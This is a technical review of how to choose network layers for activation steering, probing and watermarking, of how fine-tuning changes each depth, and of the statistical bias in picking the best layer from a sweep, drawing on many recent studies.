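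MiniCPM weakens the case further. When Wang and colleagues steered it toward joy at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27, the probability of joy rose by 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122. That is as small as the effect at layer 27 of Qwen, their main example of a layer where steering fails. The same procedure raised the probability by 0.415 in Phi-4. If MiniCPM barely responds to steering, its peak at layer 19 could just be the highest point on a noisy curve, which would leave two models supporting the band.

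### Stable, but not yet settled on a word

To explain why steering peaked before the last layer, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to 90 runs of Qwen, covering 30 prompts and three emotions. The word for the target emotion first entered the lens's top 50 at a median of layer 23. It typically ranked around ten-thousandth at earlier layers, then jumped to the top two at layer 23.

They propose that the network goes through three stages. Steering works best around layer 19, the probe comes close to its highest accuracy at layer 20, and the output word is settled at layer 23. On this account, steering needs a representation of the emotion that is stable but hasn't yet determined the output word, so a vector added at layer 27 comes too late.

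The order of the stages depends on exactly where steering peaks, and the paper uses three different layers for that peak. For the three emotions combined, steering peaks at layer 18 at the lower strength and layer 20 at the higher one, while the analysis of the stages uses layer 19. Wang and colleagues had predicted that steering would peak at most four layers from where the model chooses a word. Layer 19 is exactly four layers away, so layer 18 is too far. If the peak is at layer 20, steering no longer peaks before the probe levels off. Wang and colleagues had also tested the opposite order, in which the model settles on a word before the probe levels off, and the results ruled it out.

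A vector added at the last layer can still change which word a model chooses. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a steering vector at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also has 28 layers, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. The vector at the last layer (layer 27, counting from 0) closed more than half of the gap between the original model and one with full training. It worked mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, with no steering, gave about three quarters of that gain.

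Steering at the last layer can therefore work if promoting one word is enough. Emotion steering may fail there because a direction averaged over joyful examples needs further processing before it produces joyful writing, and no layers remain to do it. A change at layer 18 can also affect later words through attention in layers 19 to 27, whereas a change at layer 27 can affect them only through the word it helps to select.

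### A formula with two factors

Wang and colleagues turn their explanation into a formula for the steering effect at layer L:

steer(L) ∝ max(0, probe(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

The first factor is how far probe accuracy exceeds a minimum θ. The second is how far the number of remaining layers, L_max − L, exceeds a minimum τ. If either is below its minimum, the predicted effect is zero. The invented figures below, for a model with layers 0 to 27, θ = 0.50 and τ = 0, show how the formula can favour a layer before the probe's peak.

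| Layer | Probe accuracy | Accuracy above θ | Layers still to come | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.49 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 7 | 0.35 |
| 24 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 27 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

The probe does slightly better after layer 20, but the number of remaining layers falls much faster, so layer 20 has the highest product.

Wang and colleagues searched for the best θ and τ separately in each model.

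| Model | θ | τ | Predicted peak | Measured peak | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 | 9 |

The close matches in Qwen and Phi-4 are weak support, because the search could adjust two numbers to match a single peak. In Phi-4, setting τ to 14 gives every layer from 17 onward a score of zero, and the predicted peak is the last layer with a nonzero score. A real test would fix θ and τ using some models and then predict the peak in others.

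The formula could not have predicted MiniCPM's best steering layer. After the probe's peak, probe accuracy is no higher and fewer layers remain, so neither factor in the formula, nor their product, can be larger than it was at the peak. The formula therefore can't place the best steering layer after the best reading layer, whatever the values of θ and τ. In MiniCPM the probe peaked at layer 10 and steering at layer 19, so the prediction had to be off by at least nine layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a further factor, specific to each model, sets a minimum depth for effective steering. Since MiniCPM hardly responded to steering, it would be worth confirming its steering peak before adding a factor to the formula.

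### Cases where reading and steering agree

Other measures of how well a layer can be read have been much better at finding good steering layers. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the discriminability index, which measures separation along the steering vector. They tested five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three models and compared the index with a sweep of layers 10 to 31. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest index gave a median of 83% of the best layer's gain. Trying the three layers with the highest index and keeping the best raised this to 97%.

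In free text, the result depended on which tokens the vector came from. The top layer gave a median of 89% of the best gain when the vector was averaged over all the tokens of an answer, but only 33% when it came from the last token. Wang and colleagues used similar averages for emotion, so neither free text nor averaging makes reading and steering peak at different layers. However, the tests left out the first ten layers, where a property can be easy to read but hard to steer, and each free-text result came from only 32 test prompts.

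Differences in how the two groups read the layers may explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues used a probe with access to the whole representation and tested whether it transferred between media, whereas Hundia and colleagues measured only along the direction they were about to add.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares a full probe with a probe limited to one direction in Chameleon-7B, which handles images and text. The full probe distinguished two tasks perfectly at all 32 layers, although interventions had their main effect around layer 5. The one-direction probe was most accurate at layer 5 but also did well throughout layers 0 to 15, so it narrowed the search without identifying the layer to intervene in.

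*CoCoEmo* (2026) steers the emotional tone of IndexTTS2, a text-to-speech system. Steering worked best around layers 6 and 8, where the emotions were also easy to separate. Steering at layer 0 made the speech much harder to understand. The paper suggests that a good layer must separate the emotions clearly and come late enough that the model's other emotion inputs don't immediately override the change.

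### Why the effect of one layer can fade

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of steering through the network. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or angry the story was. They chose layer 9 because linear probes predicted these ratings about as well there as at any other layer.

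When Bigelow and colleagues used the probe's own weights as a steering vector at a single layer, the ratings didn't change. Probes at later layers showed that steering toward happiness raised the happiness reading at first, but the increase disappeared within a few layers. When they steered layers 7 to 14 together, the increase lasted to the output. They conclude that later layers had corrected the change made at a single layer.

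But this doesn't show that layer 9 was the wrong layer. Bigelow and colleagues also tried difference-of-means vectors, which worked at a single layer. The probe's weights may rely on small differences that later layers don't use, while the difference of means may include more of what the model uses. Steering eight layers also adds eight vectors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect of a stronger vector at one layer would have lasted.

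Changing one layer may also have too little effect. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used prompts with shuffled examples that no longer demonstrated a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They replaced the final token's representation at one layer with the one from a correct prompt. This gave less than 2% of the improvement from making the same replacement at that layer and all later ones.

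Much larger steering vectors did succeed at a single layer. They were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model, and they had little effect when scaled down to the natural length. Shih and colleagues chose these two cases because steering was strong, so the ratios may not be typical. But the cases do show that a vector can fail at a layer where a longer vector in the same direction works.

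Some steering effects persist through later layers. Sinii and colleagues tracked the changes caused by their trained vectors and measured the cosine between each token's change and the average change. It was at least 0.8 at the next layer. It fell in later layers but stayed above 0.3, and it rose again near the output. The cosine doesn't measure the size of the change, so this is evidence that the direction lasts, but not that the strength stays constant.

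### Middle layers or late layers?

These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that late layers are best for steering single-word answers. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa found the largest effects at layers 22 to 24, or normalized depths of 0.88 to 0.96, and almost none at the middle layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion steering peaked at depth 0.74 and had almost no effect from 0.93 onward. The experiments differ in both the model and several parts of the method.

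The most important difference is probably the target. Billa tried to make a particular word more likely, while Wang and colleagues tried to change the tone of a whole passage. Answer length can't be the full explanation, since Panickssery and colleagues steered one-letter answers best around layer 13 of 32, and Shih and colleagues steered one-word answers at block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama. In both studies the right answer varied between prompts, so there was no fixed word to promote.

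The two studies also computed their directions differently. Billa compared prompts that had one particular next word with prompts that had other next words. The resulting vector can include the model's preparation for that word, which appears only in the late layers according to the logit lens. Wang and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of emotional examples, including sounds and images. Their vector represents an emotional input and may not point toward any particular word.

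The results may also differ because the vectors were added at different strengths. Billa added each vector at its natural length, while Wang and colleagues gave every vector the same length relative to the representation. Some of Billa's middle-layer vectors may have been too short to have an effect. The studies also used different measures. A change can alter the probability of one word but hardly affect the rest of a passage, so a classifier applied to the whole passage can miss it.

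An experiment with one model, one emotion and two tasks could separate these explanations. Gemma-2-2B would be a good choice because its late-layer result is already known. In one task, the model would name the mood of a story in one word, and the score would be the probability of "happy". In the other, it would continue a neutral story for 80 tokens, and a classifier would score the text for joy.

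The researchers would build two directions at every layer. They would build the first by comparing the representations just before the answer in mood questions whose answer is "happy" with those in questions that have other answers. They would build the second by comparing the average representations of happy and neutral stories. They would test both directions on both tasks at every layer, first at the directions' natural lengths and then at several fixed fractions of the representation's length, with random directions as a control. To compare layers fairly, they would adjust the strength at each layer until steering distorted unrelated text by the same amount.

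| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Target | Both directions work best at late layers for the one-word task and at middle layers for the story |
| Direction | The answer direction works best at late layers in both tasks, and the story direction at middle layers in both |
| Strength | Middle layers begin to work in the one-word task once the vectors are scaled |

More than one explanation could be right. To test the effect of the measure, the researchers could also score the first word of each continuation separately from the rest. If late-layer steering made the first word happier but left the rest of the story neutral, the two measures would favour different layers even with the same model, vector and prompt.

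## What fine-tuning changes at each depth

Fine-tuning can erase a signal that works well at the chosen layer, and choosing an earlier layer to avoid the largest changes may not prevent this. In language models, fine-tuning changes weights and representations most near the output, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. In CLIP, the depth of a watermark did not predict how well it survived fine-tuning.

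### Where the largest changes are

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares five language models before and after fine-tuning on example answers that taught them to follow instructions. The models are Mistral-7B and four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. At each layer, the paper uses centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similarly the original and fine-tuned versions represent the same texts. CKA is 1 if the texts have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both versions.

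In the largest model, which has 64 layers, CKA stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. Zhao and colleagues describe the layers between 20% and 80% of a network's depth as stable and the final layers as sensitive. But as measured by CKA, the first layers of the largest model were as stable as the middle ones.

CKA also ignores rotation, so a probe, decoder or steering vector built for the original model may fail on the fine-tuned one even when CKA is high. Suppose the original model represents two texts as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the fine-tuned model as (0, 1) and (0, −1). CKA is still 1 because the texts are still opposites, but a probe that reads only the first number now gets zero for both.

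Weights show a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on another dataset and measured how far each layer's four attention matrices moved:

weight change = √(Σ ‖W_after − W_before‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In OLMo 2 13B, the weight change rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last. The measure leaves out the MLPs, which hold most of a layer's weights.

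Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) found the same rise in a much larger study, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*. They trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters, using ten datasets on subjects such as mathematics and coding. At each depth, they measured how strongly the size of the weight change correlated with improvement on a range of tests. The weight change was largest near the output, but its correlation with improvement peaked at a normalized depth of 0.6.

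This correlation doesn't prove that the middle layers caused the improvement, since training that changes one layer more usually changes the others more too. But Zhao and colleagues also found that the choice of which layers to train affected performance. When they trained only the second fifth of OLMo 2 7B's layers, counting from the input, it solved 37.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% when they trained all layers with a similar number of adjustable weights. Training only the last fifth worked poorly in the 1B model.

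Swapping layers between the original and fine-tuned versions gave much weaker evidence. In OLMo 2 13B, replacing the first or last fifth lowered accuracy on MMLU by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. Chance could produce differences this small.

### Putting the original weights back

Another way to find out which changes matter is to undo them. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B to answer factual questions, then restored the original weights in four layers at a time. They used five training sets, sorted by how often the original model completed the facts correctly. The table gives accuracy in percent. The figures without restoration come from models trained on 240 questions, whose scores are consistent with the rest of the table.

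| Facts the model already got right | Nothing restored | Layers 0–3 restored | Any four layers from 4 to 27 | Layers 28–31 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3 | 9.8 | 55.1–57.1 | 57.6 |
| Up to 25% of the time | 58.0 | 21.6 | 57.8–58.2 | 58.0 |
| 25–50% | 59.3 | 53.8 | 56.5–59.5 | 34.7 |
| 50–75% | 59.1 | 2.8 | 59.1–59.4 | 50.8 |
| More than 75% | 54.0 | 4.0 | 53.1–54.0 | 47.3 |

Restoring the lowest layers did the most damage in four of the five cases, even though the other studies found the largest weight changes in the highest layers. Restoring the last four layers hurt in three cases. Restoring four middle layers made little difference, perhaps because the other middle layers could compensate. Ye and colleagues didn't report restoring all the middle layers together.

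The accuracy was probably only 4% because the restored layers no longer worked with the rest of the network. Missing knowledge can't explain it, since the original model already knew many of the tested facts. Ye and colleagues wrapped every question in special markers during training, and the early layers may have learned to process those markers in a way that later layers relied on. If so, the result shows that the tuned model needed the small changes in its early layers, but not that those layers store what it learned.

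### How a small weight change can have a large effect

Suppose a neuron multiplies 4,000 inputs, each 1 or −1, by 4,000 weights and adds up the results, and fine-tuning then changes every weight by 0.001. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.06. If each change has the same sign as its input, the total moves by 4. Training tends to produce the second kind of change, because the update to each weight is proportional to the input it multiplies.

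Later layers can then amplify the change, as they did with small amounts of noise in LLaMA-2-7B.

Large changes can also be unimportant or harmful. Ye and colleagues ranked individual weights by relative change, |after − before| / |before|, and found that the top 1% accounted for about 70% of the total. Much of this may come from weights that started near zero. A weight that moves by 0.001 has a relative change of 10 if it started at 0.0001, but only 0.01 if it started at 0.1. In a model trained on 1,920 questions about unfamiliar facts, restoring the 20% of weights with the largest relative change raised accuracy from 45.0% to 54.8%.

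### Similar vectors, different features

Representations can also look more stable than they are. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B for four tasks and compared each copy's representations with the original's at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26. It also passed both sets through sparse autoencoders, which describe each representation as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders were trained on the original model's representations and stayed fixed. The table gives the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models, using the largest dictionary (262,144 features).

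| Task | Raw: layer 7 | Raw: layer 13 | Raw: layer 22 | Features: layer 7 | Features: layer 13 | Features: layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relations between sentences | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Safety | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

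A vector can gain many new features and still have a cosine of 0.96 with its old direction. That cosine is an angle of about 16°, so a vector of length 100 that turns this far keeps 96 units along its old direction and gains 28 at right angles to it. If each new feature adds a vector of length 5, perpendicular to the others, the 28 units could come from about 31 features, since 31 × 5² is close to 28².

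The active features can even change completely. Suppose a representation goes from (4.9, 1, 0) to (4.9, 0, 1). The cosine is

4.9² / (4.9² + 1²) = 0.96

If the first number is a constant that the autoencoder subtracts, the remaining features are (1, 0) before fine-tuning and (0, 1) after, with a cosine of zero. Real representations often contain large values that hardly vary, such as the massive activations in CLIP, so a high raw cosine can hide changes in the parts that carry information about the input.

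The autoencoder can exaggerate a change too. It sets a feature to zero if its activation is below a threshold, so a slight drop across the threshold removes the feature entirely. Chopra doesn't report a control that turns the representations by the same angle in a random direction. Such a control would show how much of the fall to 0.557 is specific to fine-tuning. The experiment also doesn't test whether an existing probe or steering vector would still work after such a change.

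### Concept directions in an image model

Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, did test probes trained before fine-tuning on the fine-tuned model. They studied DINOv3, a newer relative of the DINOv2 model used in the watermarking experiments, before and after fine-tuning it to recognise individual gorillas. The fine-tuning pulled together the embeddings of pictures of the same animal and pushed apart those of different animals. They trained probes at every layer of both versions to tell a gorilla's sex and whether it was an adult.

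The two versions encoded sex about equally well, but the probes' directions diverged with depth. The angle between them grew from about 18° at the first layer (cosine 0.95) to 76° at the last (cosine 0.25). Some of this divergence may not come from fine-tuning, because two probes can find different directions that separate the same groups. Comparing the directions of two probes trained on different pictures in the same model would measure this effect.

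The more useful test was to apply the probes trained on each version to the other. They still worked well through most of the network but did worse near the output. This is the clearest evidence that fine-tuning is more likely to disrupt a readable signal in the last layers, though it comes mainly from one image model and one fine-tuning task.

### Reusing probes and steering vectors in language models

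Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that contain similar alarming words. Tsatsos trained each probe on a base model, then applied it unchanged to two models built from that base, the developer's chat model and a model trained to reason using examples written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. AUC is the chance that a random unsafe request scores higher than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The angles show how far the difference-of-means direction between safe and unsafe requests had turned.

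| Base model | AUC in base model | Reasoning model: angle | Reasoning model: change in AUC | Chat model: angle | Chat model: change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

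The angle did not predict the change in AUC. Even a 30° turn lowers AUC only slightly because, if two groups form equally wide, round clouds, the distance between their centres along a probe turned by an angle θ from the best direction is cos θ times the full distance. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, the best probe has an AUC of 0.92. Along a probe 30° off, they are 1.73 standard deviations apart, and the AUC is 0.89. At 76°, the largest angle in DINOv3, the AUC would fall to 0.64.

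In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe could achieve, more than the 82% to 86% this calculation predicts. Changes perpendicular to a probe's direction don't affect it, and part of the rotation was probably perpendicular.

Even if its AUC is stable after fine-tuning, a detector may need a new threshold to keep its rate of false alarms fixed, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In the base models, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous in a second set of requests. With the same threshold, this rose to 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. Tsatsos also chose layers where the probes worked well, nearly always before the last layer, so the results don't show whether probes near the output would fail as they did in DINOv3.

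Whether a direction survives fine-tuning also depends on the concept. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The direction for truthfulness was similar in both, and a vector from the base model could still steer the tuned one. The direction for refusing requests had changed, and the base model's vector worked poorly in the tuned model. This is unsurprising, since developers train models to refuse harmful requests at this stage. Causal tracing of facts gave nearly identical maps before and after tuning in Llama-3.1-8B, with correlations of at least 0.979, although the earlier Qwen3 study found a shift of six layers.

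Steering vectors reused in a related model can lose much of their effect but still help. When Sinii and colleagues moved trained vectors between related models, the vectors in several pairings produced 28% to 74% of the gain that the receiving model got from its own vectors. They moved the vectors for all layers together, so the result doesn't show which depth transfers best.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, wrote steering into the weights before fine-tuning. To make answers shorter, they strengthened whatever each layer already wrote along a direction d associated with brevity:

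W' = W + a · d·dᵀ·W

The researchers chose a separate strength a for each layer, then fine-tuned all the weights on general instruction data. The table gives the average answer length in tokens, and its last column shows how much of the original shortening remained.

| Model | Before steering | After steering | After fine-tuning | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 100% |
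| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 118% |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 122% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 29% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −3% |

No model was near the average of 73%. Answers stayed short in the three Llama models and returned most or all of the way to their original length in the other two. Yet across all the experiments, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the weight change along the steering direction. The behaviour can therefore return while the edit stays almost intact, because training can produce it in another way. Steering against refusals lost more of its effect under the same training, probably because about 0.1% of the training answers were refusals. In that case, which behaviour the new data reinforced mattered more than how far the edited weights moved.

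### Does depth explain which watermarks survive?

In CLIP, detection rates after fine-tuning didn't fall steadily with depth. Chistyakova and Pautov detected marks written at blocks 12, 15, 21 and 22 at rates of 0.983, 0.810, 0.945 and 0.864. The earliest mark did best, but the mark at block 21 did better than the one at block 15, which would be unexpected if stability by depth decided which marks last.

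The decoder reads the mark from the output, so a mark written at block 12 passes through all the late blocks that a mark written at block 22 does, plus ten more. Choosing an earlier block therefore does not avoid the changes that fine-tuning makes near the output.

The mark written at block 12 survived fine-tuning better than the one written at block 22, and the number of later blocks doesn't explain this either. If fine-tuning made every block lose 1% of the mark, a mark from block 12 would keep 89% of its strength after 12 more blocks, while one from block 22 would keep 98% after two. One possible reason for the observed result is that writing the mark at block 12 leaves more blocks to train, and those blocks may learn to carry the message in several ways at once.

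Detection after fine-tuning seems to depend more on how well training embedded the mark than on depth. Across the seven blocks from 12 to 23 that have published results, its rank correlation is −0.75 with the initial number of wrong bits and −0.39 with depth. Seven blocks with one run each are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that an owner should train the mark well at several blocks before comparing how long it lasts in each.

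Chistyakova and Pautov did not report how much each block of CLIP changed during fine-tuning, and the layer-by-layer measurements above come from other models. Restoring weights, as Ye and colleagues did, would be a more direct test. The owner could take a fine-tuned copy in which the mark has weakened, restore the original marked weights a few blocks at a time, and check whether the decoder recovers more of the message. If restoring the last blocks helped no matter where the encoder had written the mark, changes near the output would be the main cause of the loss.

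## Designing a layer sweep and reading its result

The layer that scores best in a sweep usually looks better than it is. If 32 layers were equally good and chance affected each score independently, the best score would be about two standard errors too high. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score.) Scoring that layer again on new data removes this bias. Other mistakes, such as picking a layer only because the intervention happened to be stronger there, require separate precautions.

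### Fixing the goal and the measure

A test that doesn't match the intended use can make steering look effective when it isn't. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose steering layers for seven behaviours in four language models using multiple-choice questions. Another language model then rated free-text answers for hallucination on a scale from 0 to 4. The average rating was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering either toward or against hallucination, so steering against hallucination didn't reduce it.

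An average can also hide failures, as Tan and colleagues found. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering raised the average effect for every type of training prompt but moved 29% to 43% of samples in the wrong direction. A sweep should therefore record both the average effect and the share of test prompts that move in the right direction.

Incoherent text can also score well. Hundia and colleagues found that strong steering often produced nonsense, which an automatic judge can mistake for hallucination. They kept only the combinations of layer and strength for which more than 28 of 32 answers were fluent enough, then looked for the largest effect among those.

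Deciding on the measures in advance takes little work, but testing free-text answers and side effects takes more runs and ratings. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), each existing steering benchmark covers only some of the relevant effects.

### Making strengths comparable

If the intervention strength suits some layers better than others, the sweep's results partly reflect that mismatch. Such a mismatch made the removal of biology knowledge seem to fail beyond layer 10 of Zephyr. For steering, the simplest remedy is to scale each vector to the average length of the representations at its layer, which takes one pass over some ordinary prompts to measure. But layers may still work best at different relative strengths, so a thorough sweep tries several strengths at each layer.

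Raj reduces the number of layer and strength combinations to test by searching in two stages. The first tests every layer at strengths of 1 and −1. The second tests eight nonzero strengths in a window of nine layers around the best one. In a 32-layer model, this takes at most 64 + 72 = 136 combinations, compared with 256 for testing all eight strengths at every layer. However, the first stage can miss a layer that responds only to stronger steering.

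Two vectors of the same relative length can still disturb the output by different amounts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) adjusted the strength of each vector so that all of them caused nearly the same KL divergence on neutral prompts. This makes the comparison fairer, but it requires a separate search for each vector's strength.

### Adding random directions

As in the emotion experiments, random directions provide a baseline for a vector's effect. Luo and colleagues tested an anti-sycophancy vector at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. It raised the model's preference for the intended answers by 4.23 on a logarithmic scale. None of 320 random directions with a similar KL divergence matched that, but 5% of them reached at least 2.35. An effect of 2 at that layer would therefore have been weak evidence that the vector captured the behaviour.

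Researchers also build control vectors from the same examples after swapping the labels in randomly chosen pairs, which disrupts the meaning of the labels but keeps the rest of the method the same. Four of 320 such vectors beat the original, but all four had a cosine above 0.80 with it, so they pointed in a similar direction. Researchers who use this control should report how closely the shuffled vectors align with the original.

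Strict significance tests need many random directions. With 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, which rises to about 0.03 after correcting for three kinds of control, so the test could never meet a threshold of 0.01. Running 320 directions at each of 32 layers would take 10,240 runs. Trying a few directions at every layer and running the full set only at the chosen layer is more practical.

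### Choosing on one set of data and reporting on another

If a researcher chooses a layer and scores it on the same questions, the score includes any luck that helped the layer get chosen. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured a similar problem in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scores better. With 16 selection questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on new ones, and with 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

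Scoring on fresh questions removes the bias, but the estimates are still noisy. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions on 64 unused questions, the estimated improvement was right on average, but individual estimates were typically off by about 6 points.

Raj's sweep suggests that the bias can be small. The chosen combinations of layer and strength moved the probability of the target behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.125 on the selection questions and 0.124 on new ones. Measuring changes in probability probably helped, because they are less noisy than counts of right and wrong answers.

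Holding data back leaves fewer examples for choosing the layer. When data are scarce, the researcher can split them repeatedly, each time using one part to choose and the other to score, and average the results. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this for tuned prompts that weights several candidates instead of picking one. In a layer sweep, repeated splitting needs no extra model runs if the researcher already has results for every layer on every question. But different splits may select different layers, so the average score measures the selection method rather than any one layer.

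### Repeating the training

More test examples can't show whether a second training run would give the same result. For a watermark, if R is the number of training runs at a block and N the number of test pictures, the standard error of its detection rate p is roughly

√(σ²/R + p(1 − p)/N)

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose σ is 0.03 and p is 0.95. With one run and 1,000 pictures, the standard error is 0.031. Using 10,000 pictures reduces it only to 0.030, while using five runs and the original 1,000 pictures reduces it to 0.015.

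Repeats take a long time for interventions that need training. ActiveMark took about 35 minutes to embed a mark in DINOv2, so five runs at each of three blocks would take nearly nine hours, plus the time for fine-tuning. Steering vectors need no training, but a researcher can still rebuild them from different examples to check whether the same layer performs best.

### How much chance flatters the winner

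If M layers are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score is too high by an average of

κ(M) · standard error

where κ(M) is the expected maximum of M standard normal values. Hu and Tang give 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. The results of Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, imply 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. For 32 layers, the figure is about 2.07.

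Suppose a model would answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, whichever of its 32 layers we intervene in. With 50 test questions, each layer's score has a standard error of 6.5 points, and the highest score would be about 83%. With 500 questions, it would be about 74%.

The bias shrinks when the layers really differ, because the best score then owes less to luck. If the layers' true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and e is the standard error, Hu and Tang's formula becomes

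average excess = κ(M) · e² / √(s² + e²)

With 32 layers, the excess falls from 2.07e when s is zero to 0.65e when s is three times e.

Correlated errors further reduce how much luck inflates the best layer's score. If every layer is tested on the same questions, an unusually easy set raises all the scores without favouring any layer. Neighbouring layers also tend to give similar results, since each adds only a small correction to the same residual stream. If 32 layers formed 16 pairs, with identical errors within each pair, there would be only 16 independent chances to be lucky, and κ would fall to 1.77. With four groups of eight, it would be 1.03. However, the shared error can still make every score too high or too low.

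Nelwan and Wicaksono steered three layers at once. From 4,960 fixed sets of layers, they compared the set that scored best on the test prompts with the set that scored best on separate prompts. Choosing on the test prompts improved the average result by only 0.55 points in Llama and 0.75 in Aya. Vectors from the effective middle layers had average cosine similarities to one another of 0.65 and 0.61, so many of the sets were nearly interchangeable. But the advantage was 3.8 points for the trait that had only eight usable test prompts in Aya.

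Testing every layer on the same questions also makes better use of a limited test set. Viakhirev and colleagues used 64 exam questions to choose among eight configurations of a language model. The winner's score was about 3 points too high when every configuration answered all 64 questions, and 19 points too high when each answered a different set of eight. Part of the improvement came from having more answers per configuration, which took eight times as many runs.

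Resampling can estimate the bias when no fresh data remain. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly draw a smaller sample of m questions from the N available and find the winner in each. Their correction is

√(m/N) · average of (winner's score in the sample − its score on all N questions)

On a leaderboard of 173 models and 500 software tasks, the two leaders scored 79.2%, and the correction lowered this by 0.9 points. The data were insufficient to rank the thirteen models in the leading group. A layer sweep can use the same method to report a group of good layers instead of a single best one.

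### Three candidate blocks in CLIP

Chistyakova and Pautov published three scores for each watermark position in CLIP. Only three of the listed blocks are undominated, meaning no other block is at least as good on every score and better on at least one.

| Block | Share of pictures with no wrong bits | Average wrong bits | Detection rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.938 | 0.143 | 0.983 |
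| 13 | 0.960 | 0.607 | 0.980 |
| 21 | 0.939 | 0.328 | 0.945 |

Block 21 stays on the list because it beats block 12 on the first score by 0.001, or one picture in 1,000. If one more picture had failed at block 21, it would have tied with block 12 on that score and lost on the other two.

Blocks 12 and 13 are indistinguishable after fine-tuning. They failed on 17 and 20 pictures, and the standard error of the difference is about six pictures if the two results are independent. Testing both blocks on the same pictures might give a more precise comparison, but even in the most favourable case, where block 13 failed on the same 17 pictures and three others, the evidence for block 12 would be weak. If the blocks were equally reliable, all three extra failures would fall on the same block one time in four.

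Block 21's detection rate is more than four standard errors below block 12's, so the difference is harder to attribute to the choice of pictures. A different training run could still reverse the order. Block 14's rate is 0.610, while its neighbours' rates are 0.980 and 0.810, which may mean that some runs went badly. With one figure per block, the variation between runs is unknown, so an owner should repeat the training at all three blocks before choosing.

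### Combining the criteria

Even without any noise, the best block would depend on how the owner combines the scores.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest detection rate after fine-tuning | Block 12 |
| Largest share of pictures with no wrong bits | Block 13 |
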